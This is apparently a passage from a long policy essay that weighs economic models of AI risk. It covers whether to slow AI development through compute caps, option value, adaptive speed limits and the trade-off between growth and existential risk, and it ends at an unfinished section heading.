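If compute is the bottleneck, slowing its growth has a large effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends only on the compute used for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of tasks (measured in skilled human time) that AI completes with a given reliability.

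In OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of compute slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, the model predicts that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are too late, because the forecast started from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, and METR reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The link between growth in compute and growth in task length is more useful than the dates, but the model assumes that AI labour cannot make up for missing compute, so it cannot show whether a cap would work.

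### Limits that would stop it anyway

Even without a cap, growth would not follow the equation to infinity. Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, although developers need time to design and train each new model. He calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the generation time. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite however much each cycle adds. Runaway growth in the strict sense requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.

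Ord thinks this very unlikely, because some steps always take time. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up as AI takes over research, then settle into faster exponential growth, and finally level off. It might level off because chips or neural networks have reached their limits, or because the data needed to learn some skills does not exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a research survey, similarly concludes that current systems cannot keep improving indefinitely unless they keep receiving new data, compute or contact with an environment.

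A restriction that rules out infinite growth would not necessarily keep people safe, because it could still allow very fast progress. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

He also shows that researchers cannot tell from measurements in advance whether growth will run away. That depends on the strength of the feedback at every future level of capability, and they can observe the feedback only at levels AI has already reached. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. A limit on compute could lengthen these times, since a training run of a given size takes longer on fewer chips.

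### Algorithms, knowledge and access to the world

Some critics think that restricting resources misses what matters most, which may be better algorithms. But it is unclear whether developers would keep finding better algorithms under a cap. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that past algorithmic advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more compute, so a cap would eventually stop progress.

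But the same evidence has another explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more compute. If governments froze the supply of compute, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit a fixed amount.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that an AI system's effect on the world depends less on its intelligence than on what it knows and what it can do. A mediocre system with access to a dangerous weapon can do far more harm than a brilliant one with no access to machinery, money or computer networks. Luuk would therefore restrict the actions AI systems can take and the secrets they can read.

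He supports this with a simulation in which an agent searches for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. An agent that picks a promising hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and otherwise guesses, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. When tests took 100 times as long, as they might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 900 units of time instead of nine. In a digital setting, requiring permission for certain steps reduced the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

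These results follow largely from how Luuk built the simulation. The agents cannot invent a quicker test or learn several things from one experiment, two ways a more intelligent researcher might save time. Luuk also acknowledges that his argument is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are fast, and AI research is mostly digital.

In AI research, however, many tests are training runs, and their length depends on compute. If testing is the bottleneck, as Luuk argues, limiting compute is one way to slow the development of more capable systems. Restricting access and knowledge, by contrast, reduces the harm that existing systems can do.

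## Irreversible outcomes and the value of keeping a choice open

Slower development also gives people time to find out how dangerous AI is before they decide whether to go ahead. The break-even rule leaves out this benefit because it treats restriction as a choice made once, with what people know at the time. In practice, people who restrict AI now can lift the restrictions later, but they can't go ahead now and impose restrictions after they have lost control.

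Economists studied this asymmetry in environmental decisions in the 1970s. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners can still build the road later if they keep the forests, but they can't bring back an old forest after destroying it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent. The benefit of waiting is known as option value or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

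### A worked example

Suppose a society can build a powerful AI system now or wait a few years. Building it now brings an immediate gain of 10. The system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it later brings another 50, and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case it later causes a loss of 100. The expected value of building now is 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30.

If the society waits, it gives up the 10. Suppose it learns by the end of the wait whether the system is safe. It then builds only a safe system, which gives it an 80 percent chance of 50 and otherwise nothing, for an expected value of 40. That is 10 more than the 30 it would expect from building now. An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would advise against waiting, because building later regardless of safety is worth only 20.

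People might learn nothing by waiting. If they learn the truth only with probability q, and otherwise build the system knowing only the original odds, waiting is worth 40q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 20q. This exceeds 30 only when q is above one half. So a pause during which nobody does useful safety research lowers the expected payoff and has no option value.

Waiting also loses its advantage if people can undo a mistake. If they could build the system immediately, discover the danger and shut it down before the loss occurred, they would get the early 10 as well as the 40.

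The value of waiting also depends on how likely and how large the loss is. If the chance that the system is unsafe were 5 percent instead of 20, even perfect knowledge would prevent an expected loss of only 5, less than the 10 lost by waiting. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, building the system without knowing more would have a negative expected value, now or later. Waiting would then be worth 40q, so any chance of learning would justify it. People who think loss of control is that bad could accept the technology only after safety research succeeded.

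### Learning by waiting

The example takes q as given. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how people's beliefs change while they wait. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some can't switch back.

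As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. In the numerical example, they start with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster strikes after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

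Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are the rates at which those outputs grow, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the current chance that the new technology is disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is. η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology, multiplied by the present value of what the sector would lose.

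Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4 percent, damage of one to five times output, and a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with the new technology. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the last sector should switch after about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent, and after almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent. Applying the rule to the least harmful sector gives a wait of about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. A faster-growing technology should therefore come into use sooner but reach the most dangerous sectors later.

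Faster growth is a reason for more caution in those sectors because the possible damage grows along with the technology. Faster growth also offsets discounting, as in the break-even rule, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result depends on the damage being large; when it is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Without regulation, companies would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order, starting with dangerous uses that are profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could make money for social media platforms but be disastrous for democracy. A government could tax the new technology, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems unlikely.

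The dates illustrate the assumptions and aren't forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to include lesser harms. In their model, the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so the model supports limits on risky uses more directly than limits on capability research.

### Learning by using

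That model assumes people learn equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that changing this assumption can reverse the advice. Some harms appear only when many people use a system. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once it is widely used.

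In Gans's two-period model, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. The expected value of using it for one period is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But if everyone uses it in the first period, people find out whether it is harmful and continue only if it is safe, which adds an expected 0.7 in the second. Full adoption is therefore worth 0.5 overall, though it would be a mistake without the learning.

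The answer changes if people can't give up AI once they adopt it, or if a laboratory can find the harm without anyone using AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Use reveals harm, people can stop | Use reveals harm, people can't stop | Laboratory reveals harm, people can stop | Laboratory reveals harm, people can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | everyone | two thirds | everyone | no one |
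| 26 percent | everyone | just under half | no one | no one |
| 30 percent | everyone | no one | no one | no one |

*How much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. Illustrative arithmetic based on Gans's model, with equal weight on both periods and a laboratory that always detects harm.*

The case for waiting to adopt AI is strongest when adoption is irreversible and people can learn about AI without using it. If they have to use AI to learn about it but can stop later, they should adopt it quickly, even if they are moderately pessimistic. If they have to use it to learn and can't stop, a partial trial is often best.

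Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people able to respond. The first clear evidence of a loss of control might be the loss itself, when it would be too late to respond. For this danger, learning by doing is useful only with systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident was an example of such learning, and Amodei relies on the same idea when he says researchers would have learned little from a slowdown in 2023. If this is right, developers may have to build somewhat dangerous systems to understand more dangerous ones. That is a reason to take small steps, with time for study between them, rather than halt very early.

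### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In the model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down. The company knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator. It takes more risk than society would want, because it gains more if things go well or suffers less if they go badly.

The regulator doesn't know what the company knows, or exactly how reckless it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes without paying a tax.

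The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it presumably has a reason, such as worrying test results or the hope of learning more first. Since the company is more willing to gamble than society, anything that makes it hesitate is an even better reason for society to hesitate. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result.

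Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The same economists' earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed quotas that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns.

The proof assumes a single company, a regulator that acts in society's interest and a cap that the company can't evade. It doesn't determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident became public. A good outcome is also weak evidence that taking a risk was wise. In the worked example, waiting is the better choice if q is high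 enough, even though building the system at once turns out well four times in five.

### How governments could lose the option

An adaptive limit is useful only while governments can still tighten it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose this ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. The paper assumes a similar system, in which states ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and monitor data centres large enough for such runs.

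Restricting AI computing power is easiest while most of it is in relatively few large data centres, as it is now. As more chips reach more countries, through ordinary sales and smuggling, governments will find it harder to know where they all are.

Better algorithms weaken the system further by reducing the number of chips needed to train a model until a limit on large training runs no longer covers it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 chips in a little over six years at the low end, or in less than two years at the high end.

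Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor far more places, because training may require tens of thousands of chips but a small cluster can run the finished model. Deleting the model might not reassure rival countries, since developers make many copies during training and cannot prove that they have destroyed them all. Barnett also applies this argument to models that could automate AI research, because they could help create a more dangerous model.

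People may come to depend on AI in the economy, the military and their private lives. By then, investors will have put large sums into data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and AI companies will have more political influence. Even a government that could still enforce a limit on AI resources might find it too unpopular to impose.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
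| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less training compute; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can operate and spread without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as AI development in more countries |
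| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

These ratings are judgements without probabilities attached. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, for instance how many untracked chips would be too many. The paper therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring technology, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China. According to the paper, such policies would impose "relatively small costs today".

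To see what this preparation could be worth, suppose the society in the worked example builds the system now but has a probability s of noticing the danger and stopping in time. Going ahead is then worth 30 + 20s. If s is 0.75, that comes to 45, which is more than the 40 from waiting for certain knowledge. The society should be willing to give up as much as 5 for this chance of stopping if it could otherwise wait and be sure of learning the truth, and as much as 15 if it would otherwise go ahead with no chance of stopping. Preparation can therefore justify going ahead as well as stopping, so people on both sides of a disagreement about a slowdown could support it.

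The claim that acting now is cheap is plausible for this preparation, although Barnett doesn't estimate the cost. Some of the measures would require more than paperwork. Governments would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power instead, and new chips would work only if their location could be verified.

The larger problem is that these measures do little to stop what Barnett considers hardest to reverse. Even if governments counted chips, algorithms would keep improving and a company could still train a dangerous model. Better reporting might warn governments in time, but keeping the option open for many years would probably require limits on capability research, at a much higher cost.

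### When the restriction can't be undone

The option-value argument can also count against a restriction. The OECD points out that a policy's costs, like the loss of a benefit, may be irreversible. If a government creates an institution to control AI and then can't abolish it, the restriction has also closed off choices.

Whoever ran a strict system of control over the world's compute would have enormous power and might use it to establish permanent authoritarian rule. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a blogger who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, considers this danger probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. The blogger argues that such rule could be worse than human extinction, because it could include vast suffering, and that the risk is especially high while democracies are weakening.

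Supporters of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium. thedavidsj objects that uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so governments can control it without monitoring electricity users. AI chips have many legitimate uses. After spending months looking for a technical way to detect only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, the author concluded that there probably isn't one. The author still accepts some export controls and some know-your-customer rules for sellers.

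A small danger of this kind can cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose waiting requires a control system that has a probability z of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as the loss of 100 in the worked example. Even if people are certain to learn the truth, waiting is now worth 40(1 − z) − 100z, which is less than the 30 from going ahead if z is above about 7 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of z or of the chance of losing control.

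In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) takes these dangers seriously but still supports restraint. Carlsmith argues that governments should at least make sure they can slow AI down if the evidence shows they need to, and calls this "building the brakes". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

One of Carlsmith's replies is that unrestricted development can also concentrate power, in an AI company or in the first government to develop advanced AI. A slowdown might give people time to strengthen the institutions that prevent this. So z is the risk of tyranny with restriction minus the risk without it.

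The danger also depends on who does the restricting. A company that slows down on its own gains no power over anyone. A national regulator can forbid an unsafe model without owning any models, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Rival countries would find it harder to separate regulation from AI development, because they have no neutral body they would all trust with their technical secrets. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could therefore lead to a single joint AI project, or to one country enforcing the rules through military dominance. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states that ignored the rules or gained access to shared secrets.

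Governments could reduce these risks by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and writing expiry dates into the rules. Barnett's analysis also suggests that mild controls now could make draconian ones unnecessary. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, monitoring large data centres may be enough, and people can go on using existing models. Afterwards, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters and how people use them. The milder approach depends on whether monitors can tell training from ordinary use without seeing everything else, and Barnett acknowledges that the technology for this still has to advance beyond prototypes. A government could also later extend mild controls for its own purposes.

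How intrusive the controls must be depends largely on how long they have to last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading project stopped, a project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Preventing this would mean policing research as well as chips, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require much more frightening than compute controls. He concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for a few years, but doubts that they could do so for decades.

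Carlsmith would use those years for safety research and have regulators approve each new level of capability once it was safe enough. Regulators shouldn't require proof of safety, because waiting is also dangerous. A restriction with an expiry date is less likely to become permanent, but it also limits the time for learning. If people know no more when it expires than when it began, they have given up the 10 in the worked example and face the same gamble, now worth 20 instead of 30.

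## How much risk is worth accepting for growth

When a restriction ends, people may still not know whether advanced AI is safe. Whether they take the risk depends on how much a success would improve their lives and how much a failure would destroy. The economist Charles Jones studied this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) with the methods economists use to value human lives. He had set out the calculations in a 2023 working paper of the same name.

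### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who decides for how many years, T, society will run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance δ that AI kills everyone. When the planner switches it off, growth stops and people keep the consumption they have reached. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner then chooses T to maximise

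e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. N is the population, ρ is the discount rate, and c₀ is consumption today. The function u gives the welfare from a year of life at a given level of consumption, with death counted as zero. N and ρ don't affect the decision, because they scale gains and losses equally.

Running the AI a little longer makes people richer but puts everything they already have at risk. To compare the two, Jones uses v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In symbols, v = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u′ is the welfare from a little extra consumption. The planner should continue as long as δ × v is less than g, and stop when

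v = g/δ

As people get richer, v rises because their lives get better while extra money matters less to them. At some point they have too much to lose to accept the risk for more growth.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth around $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000, so the ratio between them, v, is about 6. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. Growth divided by risk, g/δ, is then 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never runs the AI. At 10 percent growth, the planner runs it only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent risk figures "completely made up".

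| Curvature of utility | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

*The best choice in Jones's model with 10 percent growth and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. The figures illustrate the assumptions and do not measure the danger of AI.*

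### Why curvature matters so much

If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, Jones's assumptions make the welfare from a year of life 6 + ln c at a curvature of 1, 7 − 1/c at a curvature of 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) at a curvature of 3. All three equal 6 at today's consumption. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. At a curvature of 2, welfare never exceeds 7, so someone who would otherwise stay at today's level should not accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of death, even for unlimited wealth. At a curvature of 3, the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 13.

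Curvature also determines how soon people have too much to lose to accept the risk. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow 55-fold if curvature is 1, but only 57 percent if it is 2.

The yearly risks are invented, but Jones's case for caution depends much less on them than on the curvature and on the value of 6 for a year of life today. At a curvature of 1, a safer AI can lead the planner to accept more total risk. Lowering the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lengthens the best period of use to 140 years and raises the total risk from 33 to 50 percent. At a curvature of 2, the total risk in Jones's formula never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk, and at a curvature of 3 the maximum is about 2.9 percent.

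In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) take 1.5 as a central estimate of the curvature of utility, based on macroeconomic research. At that curvature, Jones's example with a 1 percent yearly risk gives about eight years of AI use and a total risk of about 8 percent. But nobody has observed how much people value consumption many times higher than today's, so any such figure is an extrapolation.

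A model with a single planner does not show how rich and poor people would disagree about the risk. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want the AI to run for over 11 years and would accept a total risk of about 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to run it at all.

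### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. In a second model, Jones's planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is worthwhile.

| Curvature of utility | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
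|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 93 | 57 | 95 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 27 |

*Highest acceptable one-time extinction risk in Jones's model, in percent.*

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk, but halving the death rate justifies a lot. This is because each increase in consumption adds less to the value of a year of life, while a longer life adds whole years at full value. Jones's baseline discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, and the death rate accounts for half of that. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. That gain alone justifies a risk of 25 percent, and higher consumption adds only a few percentage points.

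Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, discounting the future less, as in Jones's example, lowers the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more future welfare is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

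These figures are high partly because of how the model counts people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and the planner values the additional people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony counted them in other ways. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when each additional person counts fully. It falls to 36 percent when welfare depends on the logarithm of the population, and to 8 percent in a still more risk-averse version. A planner could instead count only people now alive, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in a model of life expectancy.

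A high acceptable risk isn't by itself a reason to reject a temporary restriction. Jones's second model compares adopting AI with never having it, but people who restrict AI for a few years can still get the longer lives later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further and apply the calculation then.

### Pausing to make AI safer

Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets the planner use a delay to reduce the danger. It also assumes consumption grows by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, so stopping sacrifices less growth. In the case where this matters most, the optimal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15.

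Houlden considers a six-month pause before society deploys an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. It raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

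A pause helps the planner who is keenest on growth because, at a curvature of 1, that planner runs the AI for decades, so a slightly lower yearly risk prevents a lot of danger. At a curvature of 2, Jones's formula gives a period of use of only about five years and a total risk of about 5 percent. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth then removes only about half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for six months without rapid growth. This argument assumes the planner can switch the AI off for good after five years. If people couldn't do that, a cautious planner would have far more danger to reduce.

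When the planner can choose the length of the pause, Houlden assumes that the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, waiting five years reduces it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and waiting 13 years reduces it to 0.27 percent. Houlden originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden disclosed an error in the code, which had returned choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pauses are optimal in other cases too. Houlden left the original table unchanged, so it probably understates how often a pause is worthwhile.

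Both calculations assume that waiting makes AI safer at a known rate. The rate is a guess, and much of the dispute about a slowdown is over how high the rate is.

### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much income people should give up to make it less dangerous. Because Jones counts lost output as spending, the same reasoning can apply to restricting AI resources. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk.

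Jones estimates the benefit of spending a small amount to reduce AI risk by multiplying the size of the risk, the effectiveness of the spending and the value of life. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. With a life worth $10 million and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the average is 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. The published version (2025) also concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

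The baseline figure looks too high given Jones's own value of life. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.33 percent risk of death is worth $33,000. The cause seems to be a unit mismatch in the March 2025 draft. Its formula includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one.

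If all ten years of lost consumption count, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and believes spending can halve the risk still has reason to support very large spending. At a risk of 1 percent, the case for spending depends on also valuing future generations.

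*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares scenarios of existential risk and economic growth under AI that could transform the economy. It concludes that society needs stronger safeguards to balance the possible benefits against irreversible harm.

### When faster growth is safer

In Jones's model, the planner faces no risk after switching the AI off. The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2025) challenges this assumption. If any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too, and growth may offer a way to escape the danger.

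Their argument begins with state risk, which builds up over time. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level of technology and face half the danger there. If it stops advancing while the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe passes 50 percent after about 700 years and keeps rising towards certainty. Growth can prevent this only if more advanced technology eventually makes the hazard rate fall towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster growth can't make it more likely in the end.

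Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a safer future. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. In the 2024 version, new technology always raises the hazard rate directly, but a planner can lower it by giving up some consumption. The planner gives up nothing at first, so the hazard rate rises, then falls as the planner sacrifices a growing share of potential consumption. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), the first draft, suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

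Curvature also determines the outcome here. If it is above 1, the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, people's desire for more consumption stays strong, safety improves too slowly, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The high curvature that makes Jones's planner switch the AI off early therefore also makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner buy enough safety to keep growing.

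In the simulation, the curvature is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year. Humanity then has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap forward of ten years raises this by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years of danger. A 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe from the leap itself would cancel this gain. Someone who thinks that rushing to more capable AI carries a risk of catastrophe of several percent can therefore accept the argument about state risk and still want to slow down.

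That extra danger from advancing is step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. They let the yearly danger depend on speed raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger and halves the time, so the total danger stays the same. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. A value above 1 is reasonable for AI if developers who hurry have less time to test each model before building the next.

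Suppose some amount of progress takes one year at full speed. Existing technology carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, development adds 1 percent at full speed, and ζ is 2.

| Speed | Risk from existing technology | Risk from development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| One third | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| One tenth | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| One twentieth | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.05 |

*Approximate chance of catastrophe, in percent, while society makes the same progress at different speeds. Illustrative arithmetic.*

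If the risk is 0.1 percent a year from existing technology and 1 percent from development, the safest choice is to go at about a third of full speed. If the two risks were reversed, the safest choice would be about three times full speed.

In the latest version of the paper, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and growing more slowly than that sacrifices consumption without making anyone safer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, step risk can put an upper limit on the safest growth rate, but any state risk keeps it above zero. A growth rate above zero can still be much lower than the present one, so 2PM's inference that leaders should speed up when they face danger doesn't follow.

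The planner's response can make faster growth safer. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ is the curvature and β is how strongly that sacrifice lowers the hazard rate. With the simulation's values of γ = 1.5 and β = 2, the limit is 5. But the result depends on one safety measure protecting against several dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater, which can detect an outbreak from any number of biological experiments. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be bought again for each laboratory. If each new AI model needs its own safety research, the limit is probably lower.

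The argument also concerns technology as a whole, and it can fail if only dangerous technology speeds up. In one of the paper's examples, separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology raises the hazard rate. Humanity can survive if technology grows slowly enough, but a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. People who want to restrict AI fear something similar, because they think capability research is outrunning safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow progress generally. A limit on the most capable AI might meet that test today, but would have more difficulty meeting it if AI came to drive progress in most other fields, because restricting AI would then slow medicine and safety research too.

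According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. If consumption isn't the source, growing richer gives little reason to expect less danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model meets this objection because technology raises the hazard rate directly. The current model still assumes that sacrificing enough consumption can always offset the danger from new technology, and nobody knows whether that is true of AI systems that people can't control.

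### Rivals, mistakes and unknown risks

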